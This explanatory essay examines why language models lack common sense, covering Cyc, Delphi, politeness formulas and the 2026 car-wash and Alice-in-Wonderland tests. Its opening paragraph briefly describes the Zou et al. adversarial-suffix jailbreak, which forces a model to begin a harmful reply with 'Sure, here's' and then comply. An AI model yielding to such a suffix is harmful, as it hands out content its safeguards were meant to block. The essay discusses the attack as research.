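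Each token of a response is a step of this kind. During fine-tuning, the model predicts the next word after the demonstrator's words, but in use it continues from whatever it has just written. Attackers have exploited this. Zou and colleagues (2023) searched for near-gibberish strings that make a model open its reply to a harmful request with something like "Sure, here's", after which the most plausible continuation is to comply. A reply that opens by accepting a user's mistaken premise creates a similar problem, because a careful demonstrator would not have written that opening and so would have left no example of how to back out of it.

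The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a learner never recovers from a mistake, but language models sometimes correct themselves mid-reply. One remedy from robotics, DAgger, has the expert also show what to do in the situations the learner gets into. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that this is no better than plain cloning in the worst case, though the worst case need not be typical. Preference training helps in a similar way, because the labellers rank text that the model has produced, including its mistakes. But each round of InstructGPT's training ended after a single response, so the model got no practice at recovering from something it had said ten replies earlier.

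## Why not write down rules for politeness and good sense?

Written rules are easier to inspect and correct than a trained network. Anyone can read them, check them against a case and find the one that produced a bad result. A developer whose language model is too familiar with strangers has to collect more examples, train it again and test whether something else has got worse, whereas with a rulebook the developer would change one line. Much early research in artificial intelligence used written rules, and linguists have proposed rules for politeness precise enough to put into a program.

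### A formula for politeness

The best-known proposal comes from Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, who wanted to explain why speakers of different languages phrase polite remarks in such similar ways. They start from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Face has a positive side, the wish to be liked and approved of, and a negative side, the wish to be left free to act. Criticism threatens the positive side. A request threatens the negative side, because it puts pressure on the hearer to do something. The bigger the threat, the more softening it needs, and Brown and Levinson give its weight as a sum:

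W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the request counts as in their culture.

Suppose, for illustration, that each quantity runs from 1 to 5, and someone wants to borrow a phone charger for an hour. For a colleague at the next desk, social distance (D) is 1, the colleague's power over the speaker (P) is 1 and the size of the imposition (R) is 2, so the total (W) is 4. For a stranger in a café, D rises to 4 and W to 7. Brown and Levinson rank the ways of making a request from the bluntest to the most cautious, and a program could use W to pick one from a table.

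| W | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct | "Lend me your charger." |
| 4–6 | Friendly | "Any chance I could grab your charger, Sam?" |
| 7–9 | Deferential | "Sorry to bother you, but could I possibly borrow your charger?" |
| 10–12 | Hint | "My phone's about to die and I've left my charger at home." |
| 13–15 | Don't ask | |

A program like this would be easy to audit. If people complained that it was stiff with colleagues, its developer could look up the three numbers and lower the one that was too high. But adding the numbers loses some information. A company director with D at 2 and P at 3 also gives a W of 7, so the director and the stranger in the café get the same sentence, although most people would speak to them differently.

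Finding the numbers for the formula is harder, because, as Brown and Levinson point out, they change with the circumstances. A bank manager normally has more power than a manual worker, but not when the worker is on the jury at the manager's trial. Two Americans who would ignore each other on a street in New York might greet each other like friends in the Hindu Kush. Lending the charger is a small favour in most cafés, but a large one if its owner has 3% of her battery left and is waiting for a call from a hospital. A list of job titles and prices won't supply these values. Choosing them requires understanding the situation, and someone who understands it that well hardly needs the formula.

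A developer could have a language model estimate D, P and R, but the program would then depend on judgement learned from data, and the written rule would only add the three values. The models that used overly formal words for "you" in Bangla had, in effect, set D or P too high, so adding the values correctly would not have fixed the error.

Lim, in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, found that most of the dissent from the theory concerned its claim to be universal. Critics think that negative face, a person's claim to be left alone, reflects Western individualism and matters less where people care more about their standing in a group. Japanese presents a different difficulty, because its speakers must choose between plain and polite verb endings even when remarking that today is Saturday. The wrong ending can be rude even though the remark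 imposes nothing on the listener.

Brown and Levinson's partial answer is that each culture sets its own values and only the structure is universal. This explains well why people in some countries treat strangers as friends, since D is lower there. The Japanese endings are harder to explain this way, because the formula measures threats to face and a remark about the day of the week doesn't threaten anyone's face. A developer who relied on the formula would need different numbers for each country, and in some countries different rules.

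### Cyc

Setting those numbers takes a great deal of everyday knowledge, and one project tried to write that knowledge down. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began Cyc (from "encyclopedia") in 1984. Expert systems, the hand-written programs of the time, could give good advice within one field but absurd advice outside it. A medical program given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car might diagnose measles. Lenat planned to spend about ten years entering common sense by hand, after which Cyc would contain enough to learn the rest by reading.

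Lenat's team started with encyclopedia articles and soon realised they needed the facts that the articles left out. Lenat (1995) gives examples. Nobody eats while asleep. A person's nose is normally visible, but their heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's books omit such facts, because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

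Staff looked for this knowledge in places where a writer had relied on it. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the method with the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, or to the barn if "roof" replaces "head", because they know that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads. Staff then looked for the broadest version of each fact that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and added that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life. They recorded exceptions, such as the hydra, separately.

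Cyc could combine such rules to reach conclusions that nobody had entered. Lenat and Marcus take the case of a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether the person is smiling. Cyc would need six rules:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
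- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program first assumes that the person is not smiling. It concludes from the first two rules that people love their daughters, so this person loves this girl. The person saw her take the step, so they know she took it. Because the person loves her and the step was a significant accomplishment, they are happy and smile. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption must be wrong.

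Cyc can print the whole chain as its explanation, and anyone who disagrees can say which step is wrong. But each rule holds only by default. If each of the six rules held independently in 95% of cases, the whole chain would hold in about 74%. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. When Cyc found arguments on both sides of a question, it used further rules to choose between them, such as preferring the more specific argument. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but someone from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

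Speed was a constant problem because a logic rich enough to express what people say in ordinary language is extremely slow to reason with. The team wrote over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem, and kept a general-purpose reasoner as a last resort. Lenat eventually switched off the general-purpose reasoner after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

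Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project, puts its size at 30 million rules and its cost at 200 million dollars, a little under seven dollars a rule, and 2,000 person-years of work. Some of the work was useful. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for Cyc's help. In one medical project, Cyc took statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of which were noise, and looked for causal chains that could explain them. For a patient with early osteoporosis, it traced a path of about ten steps from a mutation to a failure in how the body breaks down bone. The path also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

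Cyc did not reach the point of learning the rest by itself. Around 1991, Lenat's team expected that to happen at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995. In 2001, Lenat predicted that Cyc would have 100 million facts by 2007, as many as he thought a typical person knows. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company was selling Cyc to hospitals and banks and building a personal assistant on it. Lenat said then that Cyc lacked little except specialist knowledge. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence it ever had general intelligence.

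Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), because it needed endless data and could not develop on its own. Liu adds that the company's secrecy and insularity made things worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic to Cyc's aims, but it too suggests that Cyc's closed code may have kept other researchers away. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives.

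Secrecy helps explain why few outsiders built on Cyc, but not why its own staff, who had full access, failed in four decades to get it to learn by reading. Thirty million rules may still have been too few, but the estimate of how many were needed had already risen tenfold, and no one has a way to determine the right number.

Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that its command of language was much poorer than a chatbot's, and that it was often too slow. They propose combining it with a language model, using the model for fluency and Cyc to check the reasoning. In an early attempt, GPT-3 was given a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. It produced a plausible-looking formula in Cyc's language, but the formula had the date, rather than a person, touching the object. The error showed how much checking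 would be needed.

### Can good conduct be written down at all?

Cyc's rules had exceptions, and the exceptions had exceptions. Teachers mostly sit at work, gym teachers don't, and a gym teacher recovering from an injury does. The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that no list of such rules could capture good conduct, however long it grew.

In McDowell's account, a kind person reliably notices what a situation calls for, and this sensitivity is a form of knowledge, rather like perception. He denies that any adult's moral outlook consists of general rules to be applied to the facts of each case. He follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. If thoughtful people wrote down everything they believed about how to behave, cases would still turn up in which applying their own code mechanically struck them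 as wrong. This could happen without any change of mind, because the code had never been an accurate record of what they thought.

Suppose a rule requires you to tell people honestly what is wrong with their writing when they ask. The rule's author soon adds an exception for a man who is about to read his poem at his mother's funeral. But if the poem gets her name wrong, he would certainly want to know. The author sees at once that the exception doesn't apply, although nothing in the written rules leads to that conclusion.

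McDowell argues that kindness without a rule need not be a series of whims. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has been learning to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil can misread that one too. People agree about how to continue the series because they share a training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. Nobody thinks this makes arithmetic a matter of whim, and McDowell thinks it unreasonable to demand a firmer basis for kindness.

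Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to arguments of this type in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words such as "right" and "kind" from a limited number of cases, then apply them to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. They could not do this if the cases had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern. In principle that pattern can be stated, even if the statement is very long.

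Brad Hooker, another defender of principles, argued in the same year that people who decide each case as it comes are hard to trust, because others can't predict whether they will keep a promise. W. D. Ross had taken a position between the two sides in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that some considerations always count, such as having made a promise or being about to cause harm, but that there is no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

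The argument from patterns fits machine learning well, since a model that handles new cases correctly must have picked up some regularity from the old ones. But it is little help to anyone who wanted rules they could read and correct. A pattern spread over billions of weights may in principle count as a statement of good conduct, but nobody can edit it line by line. McDowell's argument is a reason to doubt that anyone could complete a rulebook that a program could apply without judgement. It is a weaker objection to a few firm rules whose predictability is worth an occasional bad result, and developers do write such rules into the specifications for their models.

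### Delphi

If the pattern is too long to write down, a machine might still learn it from enough judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues tried this in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) with Delphi, a model that takes a short description of an everyday situation and returns a judgement such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained it on 1.7 million judgements, which they named the Commonsense Norm Bank. They compiled these from five existing collections, some of which took their situations from advice columns and Reddit forums. Paid workers in the United States made most of the judgements.

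Delphi began as an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had some training on common-sense questions. After training on the Norm Bank, it gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of unseen examples, while GPT-3, which had no such training, scored 60.2%. Delphi could also handle small changes in wording. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and, although no one had entered a rule about meatballs, throwing a meatball rude.

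The 92.8% comes from examples in the same collections as the training data, so it measures how well Delphi predicted verdicts on familiar kinds of situations. The team also put Delphi online, where it received over four million queries, including some about less familiar situations. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had asked whether he should kill one person to save another. Delphi answered that he shouldn't. It then answered that he should kill one person to save 100 others, but not to save 101.

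People disagree about whether it is ever right to kill one person to save a hundred, but hardly anyone thinks it is right to do so to save a hundred and wrong to save a hundred and one. Training does little to prevent a model from contradicting itself in this way. The loss compares each answer with its own label and adds up the results, so there is no extra penalty when two answers contradict each other. By contrast, Cyc's staff had a tool that warned them when a new rule contradicted an old one.

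Zeerak Talat and others criticised Delphi's whole design in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Delphi estimates the probability of a judgement given a situation, p(j | s), and the estimate is only useful if the situations in the data are representative of those that call for moral judgement. Talat and others doubt that anyone could specify such a sample. They also found that many of the labels are not moral judgements, and that the data puts medical advice and religious prescriptions in the same category. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the person wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require, and only the last of these makes it an ethical question. The label doesn't record which one the rater had in mind. They also object that pooling the verdicts of people with different outlooks gives an inconsistent account of how anyone ought to behave.

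Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of the judgements people make, and do not claim that those judgements are correct. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to study ethics by looking for patterns in the considered opinions of many people. Rawls later added that theory has to correct widely held opinions when they conflict with justice. On this view, Delphi models people's opinions but still lacks the correction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is biased and inconsistent, but argue that keeping morality out of machines is not a neutral choice, since software already screens job applicants and steers cars. They continued the work and published a journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

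Calling Delphi descriptive is a fair defence of it as an experiment, and it answers part of the criticism, because a good survey of opinion may contain contradictions. The defence is weaker for the public demonstration, because someone who types "Should I…?" and reads "You shouldn't" has received advice, whatever the designers intended. It also leaves open whose opinions the model describes.

### What a label leaves out

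The label on "killing a bear to please a child" is "It's wrong". The rater may have been thinking of the bear's life, the trivial purpose, or what the child would learn. These reasons lead to different verdicts on new cases. A rater who cared about the bear would also object to killing one for its fur, while a rater who cared about the child's upbringing might have no opinion on fur. Both would give the same label here, so training on it cannot favour one reason over the other. Cyc's chain about the smiling parent stated its reasons, so a reader could dispute any step, but people had to write each reason by hand.

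A single label also hides disagreement. Suppose ten people rate a remark, and six find it polite while four find it rude. A logistic regression trained on all ten votes will give the remark a 0.6 probability of being polite, which preserves the split. If the developer keeps only the majority label, training pushes the probability towards 1, just as it would for a remark that all ten had found polite. Raters often disagreed about remarks in the middle range of the Stanford Politeness Corpus.

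Some of this disagreement depends on who the raters are. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, the study of office emails, recruited raters to match the American population by sex, age and race. Their backgrounds significantly affected their judgements, including their education, which earlier work had mostly ignored. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the team counted. A developer who hires a few dozen raters in one country is therefore making a choice, perhaps without realising it, about how the assistant will behave as well as about cost.

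More ratings from the same people won't remove this kind of difference, because it isn't random error. Accepting a taxi driver's offer of a free ride is polite in Chicago but, under *taarof*, a blunder in Tehran. As with the two "please" requests, a model without the city as an input has to give both cases the same probability, which suits neither place. A developer would have to know that the city mattered to add it as a feature, and the labels "polite" and "impolite" don't show that.

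## Why do learned systems make mistakes that common sense would prevent?

Questions omit information, just as labels do. Suppose someone wants to wash their car, mentions that the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. They do not add that the car has to be there, because they can expect the listener to know it. In February 2026 this question spread across social media when ChatGPT and several other assistants recommended walking.

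A model that recommends walking to a nearby car wash to get a car washed may lack the fact that the car has to be there, because hardly anyone writes it down. Or it may have learned the fact but give more weight to the short distance, which favours walking. The question may also be so odd that a wrong answer proves little, since people get it wrong too. Researchers have now run enough experiments on this and similar questions to tell these explanations apart.

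### The car wash test

Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through a single interface, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single run, 11 chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
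|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five that were always right were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. The average hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. On the single run, 11 of 53 models (21%) were right, and over ten runs each, 106 of 530 answers (20%) were right. Repetition did show which models were reliable. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, was right on the single run and then wrong ten times in a row.

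A model's average performance is the share of its answers that are right, and it is reliable if it gets the same kind of question right every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer, to drive, in seven runs out of ten. If it has a 0.7 chance of being right each time, its chance of answering ten such questions without a mistake is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. For a model that is right 99% of the time, that chance is about 90%.

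The usual reasons given for the wrong answer were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some wrong answers came closer to the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. When Sonar answered correctly, it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

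### Is the knowledge missing?

"Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" (2013), by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, is the classic argument that learned systems lack knowledge people rarely write down. It discusses programs that learn facts about the world by counting how often people state them. People write about what is worth mentioning and skip what the reader already knows, so how often text mentions an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias. The web text they examined mentioned people being murdered far more often than people exhaling.

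*Chatbot in crisi*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, applies the same idea to the car wash. It argues that nobody writes articles about taking the car along, so a model trained on text never learns that one must. The article offers no evidence for this, and it underrates what a model can learn from text that never states the fact. Stories and reviews about car washes mention queues of cars, drivers who stay in their seats and attendants who wave the next vehicle forward. A model can't predict such text well without in some way representing that the cars are there. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested this kind of learning in 2020 and found that language models estimated common but unmentioned events better than simple counting, but overestimated very rare ones.

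*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each question includes numbers, which can lead a model to do a calculation instead of pointing out that the plan is impossible. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this mistake 54.8% of the time, and eight of the twelve avoided it less than 30% of the time.

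Many replies mentioned the problem and then helped with the plan anyway. The model GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues took such replies from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact in a separate question. More than 90% of the answers were right. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it.

The conclusion is safe for these replies, but it was never much in doubt, since they already mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues did not go back to the replies that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 60% of those from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0. Some of these unexamined replies could reflect real ignorance.

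Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the car wash mistake, at least in models that sometimes answer correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer, to drive, in four of its ten runs. One correct answer gave the reason that the car needs to be at the car wash, while a wrong one gave the reason that 50 metres takes less than a minute to walk. What the model had learned can hardly have changed between those runs.

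Reporting bias may still contribute in another way. Text contains a lot of advice about walking short distances and very little discussion of whether to take the car to a car wash, so training on it could teach a model that advice more strongly than the fact that the car has to be there to be washed.

### A stronger cue

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly each consideration counts. They used seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. For a distance d, they calculated

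s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The team varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance ought to decide the matter. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car wash score would be negative at every distance. None of the seven models behaved like that. Their car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as their coffee scores, but from a lower starting point:

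s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car therefore acted like one more weight in a sum, as "wasting" did in the small politeness program. Suppose a model's coffee score at 50 metres is 8 and δ is −5. Its car wash score is then 3, which gives walking a probability of 95%. At a longer distance, where the coffee score has fallen to 3, the car wash score is −2 and the probability of walking is 12%. The six models that failed did not switch to driving until the distance was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

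The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving for all six wordings of the question. It had little preference for walking even for coffee 10 metres away, where its score was only 0.9, so a typical shift of −2.5 was enough to make the car wash score negative. In Opper's test, the same model was right once in ten runs. The two tests used different wordings and distances, and Li and colleagues measured the choice before the model had written any reasoning. A single result on a question like this is weak evidence of how a model will answer when the wording changes slightly.

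Li and colleagues note that their formula describes how the answers depend on the question, and that the network's internal calculation may be quite different. Other results also suggest that the strength of the cue matters. The team wrote 19 everyday questions in three versions, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the misleading cue got weaker. In Wu and colleagues' test, models fell into more traps when questions contained more irrelevant figures.

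If the knowledge is present but outweighed, bringing it up before the model answers should help. Jo (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, with 20 attempts for each set of instructions. The model scored 0% when given only the question. Adding details of the car, including where it was parked, raised the score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before recommending anything raised it to 85% alone and 95% when combined with the car details. A reply that begins with the goal of getting the car washed makes "drive" a more likely continuation than one that begins with the distance.

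The remedy can fail when it is combined with other instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same goal-first instructions on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. With those instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts, and every reply stated that the car had to be there. When they were part of a longer set, of the kind a company might use in a product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one version of the set and six of 20 with another.

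### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test without taking the car into account. Li and colleagues therefore also asked questions in which the hidden condition no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

They built 100 such pairs, covering many everyday situations. The two versions of a question differ by a word or two, such as "lamp" instead of "couch" where the couch is too heavy to carry. A hidden condition in one version calls for the more demanding option, such as driving, and the small change makes the easier option sensible. Ten models answered each version seven times. The table shows how often some of them chose the demanding option.

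| | When it was needed | When it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The first figure minus the second measures how much a model's choice depends on the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth on the paired measure because it often took the same precaution when there was no need. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to do better than the human raters, and the margin was slight. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed.

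The models did worst on conditions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination. They chose the demanding option in 73% of these cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

The pairs also cast doubt on extra instructions as a remedy. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models. One told the model to list the conditions that must hold before the user can reach the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the paired score, by 0.04 where a perfect score is 1. A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was missing. This made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding option unnecessarily in 31% more of its answers,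 while its score on the questions where that option was needed barely changed.

Wu and colleagues report that a short instruction to check whether a plan is feasible greatly reduced how often their models fell into traps. They tested it only on plans that could not work, so it may have helped partly by making the models suspicious of everything. Jo's experiment has the same weakness, because driving was always the right answer. In the follow-up, though, the replies to the goal-first instructions gave the right reason as well as the right answer.

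Graders of such tests can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers that they had already scored by a mechanical rule. When they gave it a description of the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on questions where the condition had been removed, but it made no mistakes without the description. A developer who used such a grader to produce training labels would teach a model to take unnecessary precautions.

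### Do people make the same mistake?

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But the two figures measure different things. Each person answered only once, so the poll measures how many people got the question right, and the same 71.5% might get it right every time. GPT-5 answered the same question ten times and gave different answers.

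The people in the poll had two buttons and, according to Wunderlich, no time to think. The human raters who checked Li and colleagues' questions had training and written instructions, and they chose the demanding option 96% of the time when it was needed. Haste and indifference therefore probably account for many of the wrong answers in the poll, but they are a less convincing explanation when a model writes a paragraph in favour of walking.

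Another defence of the models is that nobody would sincerely ask the question. People who ask whether to walk or drive usually have both options open, so a cooperative listener may look for a reading in which walking makes sense, such as that the car is already at the car wash. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, describes such challenges as tests of whether a model can work out what a user means. She argues that it is no surprise when a model gets a deliberately unclear question wrong.

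This would be a good defence of a reply that said "walk, if the car is already there", but most of the wrong replies in Opper's test included no such condition and argued from the distance. It also doesn't fit Li and colleagues' results well. Their raters found the wording of the questions fairly natural, at about 4 on a scale of 5, and had little trouble choosing the sensible option. The oddness of the questions may explain some of the human errors, and perhaps a few of the models', but it does not explain why models do so much worse on this one kind of condition than on others.

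### The Alice in Wonderland problem

The car wash question has an obvious misleading cue. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) found similar unreliability in what they call the Alice in Wonderland problem, which has no such cue. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because each brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

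The team made four variations by changing only the two numbers, which never went above seven. They tested each model on each variation at least 30 times. Most models were right less than 40% of the time overall, and many were never right. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. GPT-4's results ranged from nearly 0% on one variation to nearly 100% on another. All four variations require the same reasoning, so a model that had worked out the family relationship should do about equally well on each.

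Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked a simpler ability. They kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed almost completely on the original problem did well on these questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models could count Alice as a girl when asked about girls but often left her out when asked about her brother's sisters.

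The team published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, got nearly all the original variations right, but its accuracy fell sharply on a closely related problem that the team had not yet published. They suspect that the original problem was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. It went from almost no right answers to almost all on most variations, but still did poorly on the related problem. The experiment shows that training on leaked questions could explain Claude's results, but not that it does.

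Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better, but not always consistently. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed, although it scored 97% on a test of advanced school mathematics. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94% on the mathematics test and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% across three versions of the problem, and their accuracy varied only slightly. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that the training data for these two models included similar problems.

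The study uses only a handful of variations of each problem, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, and its newest models date from 2025. It is still good evidence that a model can score well on hard problems and fail easy ones. The results may not hold for the models of late 2026, which have had two years to learn the original problem from the web.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Programs had already solved an earlier test of common sense, but this didn't settle the question. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example by Terry Winograd, as an alternative to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence by conversation. A typical item is "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big." The program has to say what was too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.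 Grammar doesn't determine the answer, and Levesque wanted items that a program could not answer by looking up which words usually go together. He thought success would require knowing something about trophies and suitcases.

In the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, held in 2016, the best program got 58% right. By 2019 language models were scoring over 90%, after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a collection of tens of thousands of similar sentences. People can answer the questions without any practice.

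Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in "Back to Square One" (2021) that much of the apparent progress came from this training and from lenient scoring. Some items contained cues that gave the answer away without the full sentence. Researchers had also usually scored each sentence separately, although Levesque had designed them in pairs. A program that always answers "the trophy" gets one sentence of the pair right, so it scores 50% if the sentences are scored separately and zero if it must get both right to earn credit. Fifteen years after Levesque's proposal, Li and colleagues used pairs that work on the same principle.

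Passing the challenge showed that a system could learn to handle these sentences without the hand-written knowledge that people had expected them to require, but not that it would apply what it had learned to other kinds of task. For example, a model can correctly answer that a large trophy will not fit in a small suitcase and still give bad advice about packing.

### Do current models have common sense?

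The car wash question was common on the web by mid-2026, but Opper's polls, which let anyone put a question to a group of models, suggest that it could still trick them. Before these polls, Danilevsky had told IBM that models had learned the question and would no longer be tricked by it. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose to walk and 12 to drive. In another Opper poll, all seven models chose to drive, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 4.8 recommended walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, and GPT-5.5 did the same in a fourth poll. Each model gave a single answer per poll, so the results can't establish how often each one fails, but they show that both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still give either answer. None of the tests covers GPT-6 Astra or other models released after July 2026.

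Some researchers expect the remaining failures to shrink as models improve. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail are usually small or have extended reasoning switched off, and that a model is more likely to be right the more text it can write while working on the problem. Wu and colleagues also found that the models with the best general reasoning avoided the most traps. Opper's results only partly fit this pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the much newer GPT-5.2 was wrong every time. Opper used each provider's default settings, which may have limited how much some models reasoned.

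Others think the gap comes from learning through text. In "AI and the Limits of Language" (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language carries only a small part of human knowledge. People learn most of what they know about objects by seeing and handling them, and use words to add to it. On this view, a system trained on language alone will never come close to human understanding, however much text it is trained on. The argument explains why a model might miss something that every driver knows. But the models that answered the car wash question correctly every time had also learned largely from text, so learning from text does not make this mistake unavoidable. Many recent models also train on images, so the argument applies less to them.

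Li and colleagues make a narrower claim. They conclude from the models' behaviour that the leading ones "have not solved the car-wash problem", but they don't say what such models could ever learn. Nezhurina and colleagues see promise in models that reason before answering, although most of those they tested showed the same kind of inconsistency. New questions could test whether the gap is closing or built in. If it is closing, later models should do better on hidden conditions that nobody has yet discussed online, and should stop taking precautions when the condition is removed. If it is built in, each newly invented kind of question should expose about as many failures as the last. Retesting models on the car-wash question can't settle this, because a developer or a web page may have supplied the answer.

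The leading models can now state most everyday facts when asked, including facts that people rarely write down. It is still fair to say that they lack common sense, because they do not reliably apply those facts without a reminder. As of July 2026, nine of the ten models in Li and colleagues' paired test did worse than people at acting on a hidden condition when it applied and ignoring it when it did not.

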